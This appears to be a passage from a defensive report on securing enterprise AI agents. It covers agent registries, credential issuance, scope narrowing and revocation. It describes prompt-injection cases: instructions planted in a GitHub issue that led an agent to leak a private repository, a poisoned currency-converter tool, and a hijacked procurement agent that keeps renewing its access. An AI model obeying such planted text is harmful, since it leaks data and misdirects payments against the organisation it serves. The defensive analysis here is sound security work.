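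Many companies do not let the same employee change a supplier's bank details and release a payment to that supplier. The same rule could also help defend against a compromised agent. If the company in the procurement example had applied it to its agent, the poisoned currency converter could not have caused both steps.

In other ways, the comparison with human insiders is misleading. Investigators look for an insider's motive, such as debt or a grievance, but an agent has none. The same agent can follow instructions from an honest manager and an attacker within a minute, depending on what it has just read. Asking it afterwards why it acted is of little use, as the Replit case showed. However, a company can suspend an agent in seconds and cut its permissions without a disciplinary hearing.

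*AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* (Cosgrove, 2026) argues, in contrast, that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. Survey evidence mostly favours this view. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the 602 breached organisations it studied had suffered a breach targeting AI models or applications. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins, and cloud misconfigurations, at 27% each. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than flaws in a particular model. Standing access is also common beyond AI agents. In a January 2026 CyberArk survey of 500 US security practitioners, cited by O'Reilly, 91% said that at least half of their privileged access was always on.

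IBM found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI, but this does not show that the lack of controls caused nine in ten of the breaches. Only 40% of all the organisations in the study reported using access controls on AI models and data, so most of those without an AI-related breach probably lacked them too. The higher rate among organisations with a breach, 92% against roughly 60% overall, does suggest that the controls matter.

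One way to test the two positions is to imagine an ordinary program in the agent's place, with the same access. At Drift, Fireworks and Context.ai, the attacker used credentials and would have succeeded with an ordinary program too. The security company Noma Security found a different kind of weakness, GitLost, in an agent on GitHub. As O'Reilly describes it, the agent could read several repositories. Instructions planted in an issue, GitHub's form for reporting problems, led it to post the contents of a private repository in a public comment. This attack would have failed against an ordinary program, which would not have obeyed the issue's text.

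Even in that case, overly broad access, an old security fault, contributed. If the agent had been able to read only the public repository, it would have had nothing private to post. Narrower access would protect the procurement agent less, because that agent has to be able to pay suppliers.

Cosgrove's position therefore explains most of the known thefts, and a company whose agents have broad standing access should reduce that access first. The insider comparison is more useful for the harm that remains possible afterwards, when an agent uses permissions it needs for its job on behalf of someone who shouldn't have them. That harm may be expensive. IBM puts the average loss from prompt injection attacks at $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, although it does not say how many attacks that average covers.

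### Which causes more harm

To compare the harm from shadow AI and compromised sanctioned agents, investigators would have to record whether the organisation had approved the AI involved, whether it was an agent with its own access or only a chatbot, and how the attacker got in. They would also need to know how many agents of each kind were in use and what they could reach. Without that information, the more common category will tend to look more dangerous. Investigators also could not rely entirely on victims' reports, because a company may miss a leak through shadow AI if it does not know the tool exists, and a leak through a sanctioned agent if the logs look normal.

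No study cited here meets these conditions. IBM's surveys come closest, and suggest that shadow AI is involved in more reported incidents than organisations' own AI models and applications are. In IBM's 2025 report, 20% of organisations had suffered breaches involving shadow AI, and 13% had suffered breaches involving their own AI models or applications. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that in IBM's 2026 study the shadow AI figure more than doubled to 43%, while the figure for attacks on AI models and applications was a little over 20%. However, Cybersecurity Dive describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, whereas the 2025 figure was a share of organisations, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

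Neither group in the survey matches the categories in the table. An organisation's "AI models or applications" include many systems other than agents with standing access, and "shadow AI" includes employees who paste text into a chatbot. Every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind, so the survey cannot show how likely a breach is.

The cost figures have similar problems. IBM found in 2025 that breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with high levels of shadow AI than at those with little or none. Organisations with a lot of shadow AI may have weak security in general, which could explain part of the difference. Security Management's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* reports that, in the same year's research, shadow AI incidents added an average of $200,000 to the cost of a breach. IBM thought this was probably because they take longer to detect and contain than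 incidents with authorised AI. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison of the two, and it favours sanctioned AI.

The data on consequences also do not show whether incidents with authorised AI or shadow AI did more damage, because IBM reported different measures for each. BigID, a data-security vendor, repeats IBM's 2025 finding that 31% of security incidents with authorised AI led to unauthorised access to sensitive data, 29% to a loss of data integrity and 23% to direct financial loss. For shadow AI, IBM reported that incidents compromised personal information in 65% of cases and intellectual property in 40%.

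The individual cases suggest that the number of victims may depend more on the vendor than on whether the tool was approved. The Context.ai app, which employees could connect on their own, had hundreds of users across many organisations, according to Vercel. An attacker needed to break into only one company to collect those users' tokens, as at Drift.

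## Keeping an inventory of agents and their access

After the theft at Drift, each customer had to find out which of its systems the product could reach. A company with a current agent registry could have looked this up, but a company without one had to search system by system while any keys it had given Drift still worked.

For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten AI governance specialists at companies that were expanding their use of agents. Nearly all of them wanted a registry before anything else, to show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Both authors work for Credo AI, an AI governance company.

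### Finding the agents

No single system lists every agent, so a security team has to combine several sources, usually starting with the identity provider, the service that manages the company's sign-ins. In Entra ID, Microsoft's identity provider, a search for agent identities will miss some agents. *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's agent-building tools, Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry, may exist as ordinary application accounts. Some of these accounts have a tag marking them as AI agents, but others may not. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving Copilot Studio agents to agent identities, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a log of changes to the product and its documentation.

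The team also exports the OAuth grants, the permissions that employees and administrators have given to outside apps in services such as Google Workspace, Salesforce and GitHub. Drift and Context.ai's product would both have appeared in these lists. Each grant shows the app's name and permissions, but someone still has to find out whether the app uses an AI agent.

Other agents run in cloud accounts or on agent platforms, each of which keeps its own list of agents. In May, Microsoft (2026) released a preview of registry sync, which adds agents from other companies' platforms to Microsoft's registry, Agent 365. The initial preview connected to Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft notes that without a central registry, administrators have to track agents on each platform by hand.

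The team searches code repositories for agent configuration files, calls to model providers and lists of MCP tools. This can find agents that run as part of an automated job. The team also searches employees' laptops for locally installed agents. A Microsoft preview feature detects some of these on Windows devices, including OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed.

The procurement agent could appear as five records: an agent identity and a mailbox account in Entra ID, a connected app in the contract repository, a project on a cloud platform, and a configuration file in a code repository. The team merges them by matching identifiers that the systems share, such as an application ID. A matching name is not enough, because the test and production copies of an agent may have the same name but different keys. The merged entry should keep all the original identifiers, so an investigator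 who finds one in a log can look up the agent.

### A sample entry

A complete entry for the procurement agent might look like this, with invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name and status | Procurement agent, AG-014; approved, in production |
| Purpose | Order office supplies and equipment, correspond with existing suppliers, pay recurring invoices |
| Sponsor | Head of purchasing; deputy: purchasing manager |
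| Technical owner | Lead engineer, finance systems |
| Where it runs | Company cloud account, "purchasing" project; model and version as listed in the project's configuration |
| Source identifiers | Agent identity, mailbox account, repository app ID, cloud project ID, code repository |
| What starts it | Chat messages from purchasing staff; new supplier emails; a nightly schedule |
| Autonomy | Pays recurring invoices alone; places other orders only when a manager asks |
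| Tools | Mailbox, contract search and editing, payments, web search, currency converter (outside vendor) |
| Data | All supplier contracts, supplier emails, bank details, payment history |
| Credential A and its permissions | Agent identity for the finance system: pay any supplier |
| Credential B and its permissions | Refresh token for the contract repository: read and edit every contract |
| Credential C and its permissions | Mailbox account: read its mail and write to any address |
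| Credential D and its permissions | API key for the currency converter: read exchange rates |
| Delegations to the agent | From the manager who requests an order, for that order only |
| Agents it can call | Spending-report agent, which reads the whole finance ledger under its own identity |
| Agents that rely on it | Invoice-matching agent, which treats the contract prices as correct |
| Last run | 4 December 2026 |
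| Last and next review | 7 September 2026; 8 March 2027, or earlier if anyone adds a tool, data source or permission |
| Retirement | Revoke credentials A to D, close the mailbox account, notify the owners of both connected agents |

The specialists whom Elsayed and Jones interviewed wanted much the same information on an "agent card", along with evidence that the agent had only the access it needed. Elsayed and Jones suggest generating cards automatically from the agent platforms, which would help keep technical fields such as tools and permissions up to date. A person still has to write down the agent's purpose and agree to be responsible for the agent.

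### Tracing what each credential can reach

If someone stole credential B and the registry contained only the agent's name, department and status, the security team could not tell from it that the thief could rewrite every contract. With the full entry, the team could see this within a minute and start checking recent edits.

Even a full list of the procurement agent's own permissions would not show all the data it can reach. It can ask the spending-report agent how much of a department's budget is left. To answer, the reporting agent reads the whole ledger, which in this example includes salaries. An attacker who controlled the procurement agent could therefore ask about salaries, although none of its four credentials opens the payroll records. Arrakis Security, a start-up that sells monitoring for AI agents, found this arrangement in real companies. *Forgotten AI agents may still access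 sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that some agents could pass a task to another agent that ran under its own credentials. The first agent received output that depended on the second agent's permissions, without being granted those permissions itself.

To trace this kind of access, the team starts with one agent's credential and lists the systems it opens. It then lists the other agents that this agent can instruct, adds the systems their credentials open, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Elsayed and Jones's interviewees wanted the result shown as a map, with direct connections separate from second- and third-degree ones. The map shows the most an agent could reach, since the spending-report agent, for example, may refuse to give out salaries. A team that treats every link as equally dangerous will soon conclude that every agent can reach everything.

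People can gain access through an agent as well. One interviewee, who worked in healthcare, described an employee who is allowed to see patients' health records and builds an agent that runs with that employee's access. If the employee shares the agent with a colleague who isn't allowed to see the records, the colleague can get them by asking the agent. The sample entry therefore also lists who and what can start the procurement agent.

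### Comparing the registry with running agents

A registry becomes inaccurate as soon as someone deploys an agent without adding it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend periodic reconciliation, which means comparing the registry with the agents that are actually running. The comparison might show that the procurement agent has a new tool, an unregistered agent is reading the customer database, and a registered agent has not run since spring. The team would ask the procurement agent's owner about the new tool, and remove the tool if nobody had approved it. The team would also block the unregistered agent until someone could explain it, and ask the idle agent's sponsor whether to retire it.

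*AI Trust OS* (2026), a paper on automated AI governance, describes a program that runs scheduled scans for unregistered AI systems. It collects traces, the activity records that AI systems send to monitoring services, and looks up each trace's source in the registry. If a source has no entry, the program creates one with the status "pending review", flags it as needing an owner and a risk rating, and prompts an administrator to review it. It also records every scan, including those that find nothing, so auditors can confirm that the scans took place. But the program can find only systems that send traces to a service it monitors, and creating an entry does not stop an agent from running.

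Stopping an unregistered agent requires the company's systems to refuse identities that are not in the registry. In Entra ID, an administrator can label the approved agents and block access tokens for all others. Microsoft recommends running blocking policies in report-only mode first to see what they would affect.

This method has gaps. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a policy for agent identities does not apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the token's subject is the user. Microsoft has a separate policy for that case. The policy would also not cover agents that run as ordinary application accounts, since Entra ID treats them like any other application. A strict block could make the inventory worse. Microsoft warns that it may push teams to build agents on ordinary accounts, where they are harder to tell apart from other software.

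### From approval to retirement

Before the procurement agent goes live, someone must agree to be accountable for it. Microsoft Entra ID divides this responsibility between sponsors and technical owners. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor, who understands what the agent is for and decides whether the company still needs it. An optional technical owner manages its settings and credentials. During an incident, the sponsor can judge whether the agent's behaviour was expected and disable the agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on.

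The person listed as sponsor may still be the wrong one. If an employee creates an agent identity through an application and does not name a sponsor, Entra ID can automatically make that employee the sponsor. A developer could become the sponsor of the procurement agent this way without knowing anything about purchasing.

Six months later, the purchasing department wants the agent to vet new suppliers as well. The agent can already search the web and write to any address, so its permissions may not need to change, but its inventory entry does. An email asking an unknown company for bank details would have looked suspicious under the old purpose, but is now part of the job. The sponsor should update the purpose and ask for a new security review before the agent starts the extra work.

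If the head of purchasing leaves and the company has named a group as sponsor, which Entra ID allows for some types of group, the remaining members can take over. Microsoft also has lifecycle policies in preview that can set a minimum number of sponsors and require regular confirmation that an agent is still needed. Changing the sponsor's name in the registry does not replace any tokens that the former head approved, so the new sponsor has to arrange that separately.

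When a company retires an agent, it has to remove the agent from every system it could use. South describes a draft extension of SCIM, the standard companies use to create and remove staff accounts across many services. The extension would give each agent its own record, with owners and group memberships. Deleting the record would signal connected services to remove the agent and its access. The extension is experimental, and the company would have to remove the agent manually from any service that does not support it.

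*Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) tests a narrower measure on Amazon's AgentCore platform. An agent that needs help with a task searches the registry for another agent. The search leaves out drafts and deprecated agents, so a retired agent gets no new work through it. The paper concludes that this makes lifecycle rules enforceable instead of advisory. That is true of the search, but a caller that already has the retired agent's address might still reach it, and the agent's tokens work until they expire or someone revokes them.

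### Dormant agents

Many companies seem never to retire their agents. Pogorelec reports that Arrakis examined thousands of agents in customers' production environments over 12 weeks and measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said nobody removes them because "in most companies nobody owns it".

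A dormant agent is dangerous if an outsider can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents would start in response to an unsigned webhook (a web request that does not prove who sent it) from outside the organisation. Once running, such an agent has all the access its stored credentials allow. Of all the agents in the study, 22.9% had at least one unsecured trigger, and 19% used keys or tokens that never expired and were stored in the agent's configuration.

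Some of the inactive agents may have been between scheduled runs. An agent that prepares quarterly accounts would count as dormant after 60 days but not after 180, so quarterly schedules cannot explain the 44%. A company that automatically disables idle agents could also cut off a quarterly agent's access just before it was due to run. Microsoft's preview inactivity policy notifies owners after 60 days, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455.

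Arrakis also found that 70% of agents connected to at least one sensitive service. Its definition of "sensitive" includes AI services and marketing platforms as well as cloud storage, so the figure does not show how many agents could reach confidential records.

Arrakis has a commercial interest in these results because it is building a monitoring platform, for which CTech reports it has raised $8 million in seed funding. Its customers may not be typical, and a few large ones could account for much of the result. Still, Arrakis counted agents in working systems, which is better evidence of dormancy than estimates from security staff.

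### Surveys of visibility and ownership

In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online. Token Security, which sells security for AI agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The survey found that 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, but 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year, and 41% had done so several times.

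The answers show that discovering unknown agents is common, but not how many agents remain hidden. The press release's headline, "82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments", describes agents as unknown even though security teams had already discovered them. The alliance also treats the discoveries as contradicting the respondents' confidence. If both percentages cover the whole sample, at least half of the respondents reported both a discovery and confidence. Some were probably overconfident, but others may have felt confident because their search had just found something.

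The survey's findings on retiring agents fit the Arrakis data. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the survey's report, states that 59% of respondents clearly document what their agents are for and 68% review permissions. But only 21% have a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 19% are highly confident that they retire them fully.

The alliance asked about ownership in an earlier survey, *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026). Only 15% of respondents said that 76–100% of their agents had a defined owner. The most common answer, from 34%, was that 26–50% had one. 43% of respondents used four or more agent platforms, so their security teams would have at least four lists to merge. The alliance collected 445 responses online in September and November 2025, according to the press release, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026).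 Zenity, another seller of agent security, funded this survey and co-wrote the questions.

Neither survey can show how many unregistered agents companies have, because respondents cannot count agents they do not know about. Nor can the surveys show that a registry prevents incidents, which would require comparing similar companies with and without one. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, which limits the sponsors' influence, but each sponsor helped choose questions about a problem its product is supposed to solve. People who answer a survey about AI agents may also have more agents, or more trouble with them, than those who ignore it.

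### What inventories miss

Some agents exist too briefly to appear in a periodic inventory. If the procurement agent creates three sub-agents to compare quotes and they finish within a minute, a nightly reconciliation would not find them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see sub-agents or long chains of delegation.

One solution is to register the template the agents are created from. Microsoft calls this template a blueprint in Entra ID and says security teams can apply the same access controls to every agent created from it. The logs then have to show which agent acted and which agent created it. Registering the template does not help if the sub-agents run inside the procurement agent's program and use its token, because they then have no identities of their own.

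Agents inside purchased software are also easy to miss. An accounting product may gain an agent in an update, and if the vendor runs it, the agent will not appear in the customer's cloud accounts or code. In the January survey, 40% of respondents named software services with built-in automation as a place where unknown agents appear. An employee can also bring a vendor's agent into Entra ID by accepting a consent request. According to Microsoft, administrators cannot disable such consent for agents without disabling it for other applications. The security team may have to ask each vendor which features use agents and what those agents can access.

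Shared accounts create a different problem, because even a complete registry may not identify who acted. If the procurement agent and the invoice-matching agent use the same key, a payment in the finance log could have come from either. If an agent works through an employee's account, the payment could also have come from the employee. A security team that disables a shared account to stop a suspicious payment will also cut off every other person and system that uses it.

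## Issuing, limiting and revoking an agent's credentials

If the procurement agent has its own identity, the security team can shut it off without locking out anyone else. To shut it off completely, the team has to know how the agent gets its tokens, including the one that lets it pay for the forty headsets, because an attacker may be able to get tokens the same way.

### Proving which program is asking

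The procurement agent has to prove its identity before any service gives it a token. Many companies use a static API key for this, which works for anyone who has a copy. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the internet standards body IETF, calls static keys an antipattern for agent identity. Such a key isn't tied to a particular program, usually lasts a long time, and is hard to replace. The draft instead treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that gets its identity from the platform it runs on.

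SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is the best-established way to identify workloads. It gives each workload a name written as an address, such as spiffe://company.example/procurement-agent. Since anyone could claim that name, the agent also needs a signed document that proves the name belongs to it.

SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, issues these documents. According to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, a helper program runs on every machine. SPIRE first verifies the machine. When a process requests an identity, the helper gets details about that process from the operating system. If the details match what the company registered for the procurement agent, the helper gives the process its signed document.

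A SPIFFE identity document can be a certificate or a token. SPIFFE advises using certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can reuse it. To use a certificate, the agent must prove that it holds the matching private key, which it never sends. Certificates work less well when a proxy sits between the agent and the service, because the proxy ends the encrypted connection and opens a new one.

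According to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, the keys last an hour by default, and the software delivers new ones automatically. A thief who copies a key can impersonate the agent only until the key expires.

*AI Identity* points out that this kind of identity authenticates "the container and not the content". SPIRE can confirm that the approved program is running on an approved machine, but it can't confirm what the model will do after reading a supplier's email.

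### From identity to access token

To pay anyone, the agent needs an access token as well as its identity document. An authorization server issues these tokens under the company's rules. When the agent acts for the office manager, the manager signs in to that server and approves the access. The server then sends the agent a code, which the agent exchanges for an access token while proving its own identity. No manager is present for the overnight invoices, so the agent proves its identity and requests a token in its own right. In both cases, Kasselman and colleagues want the agent to use its short-lived identity credential rather than a permanent password.

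The finance system can either verify the resulting token's signature itself or check with the authorization server whether the token is still active. Checking only the signature avoids a call to the server, but the finance system may then keep accepting a token that the company has already revoked.

The draft also forbids giving the language model access to any credential. The orchestration layer can attach the token after the model has proposed a payment, so a malicious email cannot cause the model to reveal the token, though it can still cause the model to propose the payment.

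### A token for the headset order

To get a token that identifies both the manager and itself, the agent can use token exchange. It sends the authorization server one token that represents the manager and another that represents the agent. If it sends only the manager's, Jones and colleagues explain, the result can only be impersonation. A simplified version of the new token might look like this:

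```
{
  "issuer":     "company sign-in service",
  "audience":   "finance system",
  "subject":    "office manager",
  "actor":      "procurement agent, AG-014",
  "scope":      "create payment",
  "task":       "order 2291, 40 headsets",
  "limit":      "March supplier only, up to £1,600",
  "issued at":  "14:00",
  "expires at": "14:15"
}
```

The subject is the person whose authority the agent is using, and the actor is the agent. The audience is the only system that should accept the token. A real token would have shorter field names, times written as numbers, and a signature that lets the finance system detect any change.

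Most of these fields have standard equivalents, but "task" and "limit" are additions for this example, so the company would have to define them and program the finance system to enforce them. A draft standard for transaction tokens describes similar restrictions within a single service. The service's components pass a request among themselves with a token tied to one transaction and its details, such as the amount. A thief who found that token in a log could not use it to make a larger payment.

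The agent should also request a separate token for each system. Jones and colleagues note that a request for several permissions at several services covers every combination of them. A request for one token to read and write at both the contract repository and the finance system would cover four kinds of access, but the agent only needs to read a contract in the first and create a payment in the second.

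Even a narrow token can go out of date. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued. If purchasing cancels the order at 14:05, the token will still permit the payment until 14:15. Ibrahim and Li propose checking each request against a current record of who has delegated what to whom, including conditions such as "only inside the corporate network".

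### What shared accounts and impersonation lose

When the agent pays with this token, the finance system can log the order, the manager and the agent. If the agent impersonated the manager instead, the system would identify only the manager, and stopping the agent from within the finance system might require an administrator to block the manager too.

Shared API keys hide which agent acted, and they seem to be common. According to figures cited in *AI Identity*, 45.6% of organisations run agents on them, and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities.

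According to Carleton (2026) in *Workload Authorization Grant*, companies give all the agents in an installation the same credential because the employee who creates an agent is usually not allowed to issue credentials for the systems it will use. Getting a separate credential for each agent would mean asking an administrator every time.

Carleton proposes that an administrator configure each service once to trust statements signed by the company's agent platform. The platform then signs a short-lived statement for each agent (five minutes in Carleton's example), containing a permanent identifier that stays the same if someone renames the agent. The service accepts a new agent the first time it appears, so nobody has to register it there.

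This would restore individual names in the logs, but it would also make the platform more valuable to an attacker, who could use its signing key to invent agents that the service would accept. Carleton works at Anthropic but describes the proposal as an exploratory personal draft. Most of its sections, including the one on security, are still placeholders.

### Handing work to another agent

Before ordering the headsets, the procurement agent asks the spending-report agent whether the purchasing budget can cover them. The spending-report agent has its own access to the whole ledger, but it could answer more safely with authority passed down from the manager and narrowed at each step.

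The office manager may be allowed to see several budgets and approve orders up to £5,000, but for this order the procurement agent receives permission to see only one budget and spend up to £1,600. It gives the reporting agent permission only to read that budget's balance, and only for five minutes. Neither the reporting agent nor any agent it calls can spend anything. Each hand-off must narrow the permitted actions, a rule that *AI Identity* calls scope attenuation.

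Token exchange can record the chain. The token that reaches the ledger lists the manager as the subject, the reporting agent as the current actor and the procurement agent as a previous one. Under the standard, however, the receiving system must ignore previous actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the ledger can log the procurement agent's involvement but cannot refuse the request because of it. The standard also doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the old one, so the company has to set that rule on its authorization server.

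Zhou and Zhang describe research systems that build the rule into the token. One uses macaroons, tokens that let a holder add restrictions nobody can later remove. The procurement agent could add "balance only" before passing the token to the reporting agent, which could not undo the restriction. But some of these systems use a model to choose the permissions, and if the model chooses too many, the token will be cryptographically valid but too broad.

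Narrowing also fails if a program forwards the token it received. If the procurement agent sent its payment token to the currency converter, a compromised converter could try to use it to make a payment. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that tools exchange an incoming token for a new one before calling another service. South reports that tools connected through MCP often rely on custom code for this step, because the protocol has not fully standardised it.

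### How long a stolen token works

A token stolen at a random point in its lifetime will keep working, on average, for half that lifetime. That is 45 days for a 90-day token and 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token.

The average can make short lifetimes seem safer than they are, because some thefts are very quick. At Cloudflare, the attacker's bulk export took a little over three minutes. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment would remain valid long enough for that export almost 80% of the time. The short lifetime would have hindered the preceding five days of exploration much more, provided the attacker could not get another token.

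The theft may not happen at a random time either. An attacker who keeps access to the agent's token store can wait for a new token, use it for the full 15 minutes, and then take the next one.

A thief with a stolen refresh token does not need even that. If the procurement agent's refresh token lasts 90 days, the thief could keep obtaining 15-minute access tokens for 45 days on average.

One defence is to require the agent to prove its identity at every renewal, so that a thief also needs the agent's private key. The company can keep that key in hardware designed not to release it. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server skips this identity check during token exchange, anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. An attacker who controls the agent's machine could still use the key there without copying it.

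Another defence is not to issue refresh tokens. Carleton's draft forbids them, and Jones and colleagues say servers typically don't issue them when an agent exchanges one temporary credential for another. The agent then requests a just-in-time credential for each task, so it has no long-lived credential to lose. This is harder for work that continues after the user has signed out.

Short credential lifetimes do much less against prompt injection. Suppose the procurement agent reads an email containing malicious instructions and starts following them. When its identity credential expires, SPIRE confirms that the right process is running on the right machine and issues another. The authorization server then authenticates the agent and renews its access to the finance system. The agent can keep renewing its access and following the instructions for as long as the malicious text stays in its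 memory.

Each renewal gives the company a chance to refuse the agent new credentials. Kasselman and colleagues suggest checking the agent's condition each time, including its software and configuration, and issuing no credentials if the check fails. An email containing malicious instructions changes neither, so a refusal would usually depend on another system having flagged the agent's behaviour.

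The company can require the manager to approve each new token for payments on the manager's behalf. The draft specifies that the authorization server has to issue a grant for the approval, and that a click in the agent's own chat window is not enough. If the server sends the approval request to the manager's phone, a hijacked agent cannot fake the manager's response. The manager could still approve a fraudulent payment that looks like an ordinary one.

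### Taking the access away

To suspend the procurement agent, the security team has to remove every way it could get a working credential. The order matters, because an agent that can still sign in could replace credentials the team has just revoked.

1. The team disables the agent's identity at the authorization server and removes its registration from SPIRE. The agent can no longer obtain new credentials, but those it already has may still work. Its SPIFFE certificate, for example, could last up to another hour.
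2. The team revokes the agent's refresh tokens, including any based on a manager's approval. The contract repository may have issued its own, so the team has to check there as well as at the company's sign-in service.
3. The team ends the agent's open sessions and cancels its access tokens. A finance system that checks each token with the authorization server will refuse the next request. One that checks only the signature needs a separate notice, or it will accept the token until it expires.
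4. The team withdraws the access that the agent passed to others. Token exchange does not link the old token to the new one, so cancelling the procurement agent's token does not automatically cancel the reporting agent's.
5. The team replaces every secret the agent could read, including passwords in suppliers' emails and keys in contract files. This step comes last because an attacker who still had access could read the replacements.

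For the third step, Kasselman and colleagues recommend the Shared Signals Framework, a standard way for systems to notify one another that an account has lost access or become risky. A system that receives such a notice must stop using the cancelled token. Systems don't have to subscribe to the notices, so the team has to know which ones do.

The outside vendor issued the currency converter's API key, so the team has to cancel it separately with that vendor, as some Drift customers had to do with their own keys.

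Revoking credentials also does not cancel work already under way. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue after the agent that instructed it has changed its plan, and that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. A payment already in the finance system's queue may need no further token, so someone has to find and stop it.

Under Carleton's proposal, the platform retires an agent when it stops signing statements for it. If statements last five minutes and access tokens last 15, the agent could keep its access for up to 20 minutes after retirement. This would happen if it received a statement just before retirement and exchanged it for a token just before the statement expired. The proposal has no signal to notify other services that the agent has been permanently retired.

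### Withdrawing one delegation

A company sometimes wants to stop one agent from using another while keeping both running. Suppose the procurement agent and a travel-booking agent both send payments to a shared checking agent, which passes some of them to an identity-checking agent at an outside vendor. The company wants the procurement agent to stop using the checking agent. If it revokes the credentials of the checking agent and every agent below it, travel bookings will stop too.

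Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose withdrawing the link between two agents, which they call edge revocation. They treat delegations as a graph in which arrows run from a trusted starting point, here the company, to each agent. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken route from the company still reaches it. In their notation, the agents that should lose authority when the company withdraws a link *e* from the graph *G* are:

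*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

These are the agents that the company could reach before the withdrawal but not after. The table applies the rule to the payment checks and compares it with simpler methods.

| What the company withdraws | Who should lose authority | What a simpler method does |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement's link to the checking agent | Nobody, because the travel agent's route remains | Revoking everything below the link cuts off the checking agent and the vendor's agent |
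| The same link, if the travel agent had never used the service | The checking agent and the vendor's agent | Revoking only inside the company misses the vendor's agent |
| Both links at once | The checking agent and the vendor's agent | Working out each withdrawal separately and combining the results cuts off nobody |

The third row shows a mistake that is easy to make during an incident. Either link alone keeps the checking agent authorised, so a program that evaluates the two withdrawals separately revokes nobody's access, even though the agent should lose access once both links are withdrawn. Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals in random graphs, and evaluating withdrawals one at a time left at least one agent wrongly authorised in about 21% of the sets.

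They also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 withdrawals where a shared agent still had another valid route to its authority, VERA kept the agent authorised every time, while revoking everything below the withdrawn link never did. Revoking only within one organisation failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost authority.

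The study judges every method by VERA's own rule, so VERA's perfect score largely follows from its definition. How often the simpler methods' results differ from VERA's is more informative, and that depends on how many shared agents companies have. Among 47 workflows from 28 publicly available LangGraph applications, 31 had at least one component with more than one parent. This suggests sharing is common, although a component does not necessarily hold its own credentials.

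The rule also assumes that any one route is enough, so it would give the wrong answer if the checking agent needed approval from both procurement and travel. If the two agents granted different permissions, the company would have to apply the rule to each permission separately.

If a procurement agent is hijacked, withdrawing one of its links is not enough. Liu and colleagues say revoking a whole agent suits cases such as a stolen key. The company could disable the procurement agent, withdraw all its outgoing links at once, and use VERA's calculation to see which other agents should keep working. But the checking agent might already have read malicious text from the procurement agent, and the graph does not record that.

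VERA calculates which agents should lose authority but does not send out the notice. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the calculation takes about two milliseconds, and another organisation can verify the signed evidence in under half a second. Getting the notice to everyone who needs it takes longer. Liu and colleagues suggest estimating the exposure by multiplying the agent's rate of activity by the sum of the token's lifetime and the delivery delay. An agent that makes two payments a minute, with a 15-minute token and a five-minute delay, could make 40 payments after the company withdrew its authority.

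### Final standards, drafts and static keys

A company can already build much of this with finished specifications. OAuth 2.0 and token exchange are published standards, and Kasselman and colleagues describe SPIFFE as widely deployed and mature. Their own draft combines these parts for agents. According to its status page, an IETF working group had adopted the draft by September 2026, but it was not yet a standard. The specification for transaction tokens is also still a draft.

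Existing specifications define no consistent format for naming an agent in a token, so companies rely on vendors' own conventions, according to the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026). The draft would distinguish the person who authorised the action, the agent performing it and the software registration through which the agent connects.

People who work on these standards disagree about how much is missing. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an account from people behind the Kasselman draft, argues that the problem is "an assembly gap", not a lack of standards. *AI Identity* considers the gaps structural and not fixable by more engineering alone. The assembly view is mostly right for the headset payment, which stays within one company. It is less convincing for the vendor's identity-checking agent, because no final standard ensures that authority narrows across several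 hand-offs or that a withdrawal reaches every organisation in the chain. Booth and colleagues still list how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys as an open question.

Older systems, such as a finance system built before these standards, may accept only a password or a fixed key, not a SPIFFE certificate or a delegation token. Kasselman and colleagues allow the agent to exchange its main credential for one that the older system accepts. That works only if some service can issue a suitable temporary credential, and for many old systems the only credential it could issue is the same fixed key.

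The company can at least keep that key away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a design in which a separate custodian program holds the credentials. The user approves a specific operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out the operation itself. To cut off one agent, the company changes a setting in the custodian and leaves the key in place for the others. The old finance system receives the same key every time, so only the custodian's log shows which agent made a payment. The custodian also becomes an attractive target, like the cloud environment where Salesloft kept its customers' tokens.

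## Fitting permissions to the task

The custodian that holds the old finance system's key needs a rule for which payments to make. The company needs a similar rule for every other permission it gives the procurement agent. In practice, agents often get far more access than their tasks need, and they do not always use the least powerful tool they have.

### How much excess agents have

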